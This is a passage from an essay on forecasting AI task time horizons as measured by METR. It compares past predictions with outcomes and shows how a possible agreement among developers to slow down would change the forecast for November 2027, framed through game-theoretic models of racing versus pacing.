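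Predictions of these changes have had mixed results. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that AI might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. It had reached little more than two hours by then, but about twelve by the following February, so the arguments were right about the acceleration but about half a year early. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted in early 2026 that progress would slow down that year or the next, once developers were spending a sizeable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Horizons were still growing about tenfold a year that November, but the prediction runs to the end of 2027.

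The trend also depends on what companies decide. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best public model will reach about 270 hours by November 2027. If the leading developers agreed to move at half that speed, it would reach about 86 hours. This threefold difference is larger than the measurement error that ErnestScribbler found, so the forecast for next year depends more on whether a few companies keep racing than on how well METR times its tasks.

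Game theory can help predict when companies could switch between racing and pacing, though not when they will. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms may either race or pace when the hazard is intermediate. A small event may then move everyone from one to the other. The outcome depends on what each company expects the others to do, and companies may hide those expectations or not know them.

Opinion among AI leaders shifted suddenly over a weekend in September 2026. Hassabis's and Amodei's remarks at Davos had given good reason to think a sudden shift was possible, but no reason to expect it that weekend. Even someone who had predicted the timing might have wrongly expected METR's trend to slow afterward, but it showed no sign of slowing by November.

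A forecaster who can't say when a turning point will come can still estimate its probability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that developers will move at half speed over the next year. The average forecast for the best time horizon in November 2027 is then about 235 hours. That average is a poor guide, because the model implies that the time horizon will be either 86 hours or 270 hours. A minister would learn more from seeing both forecasts and the 20% chance of a slowdown.
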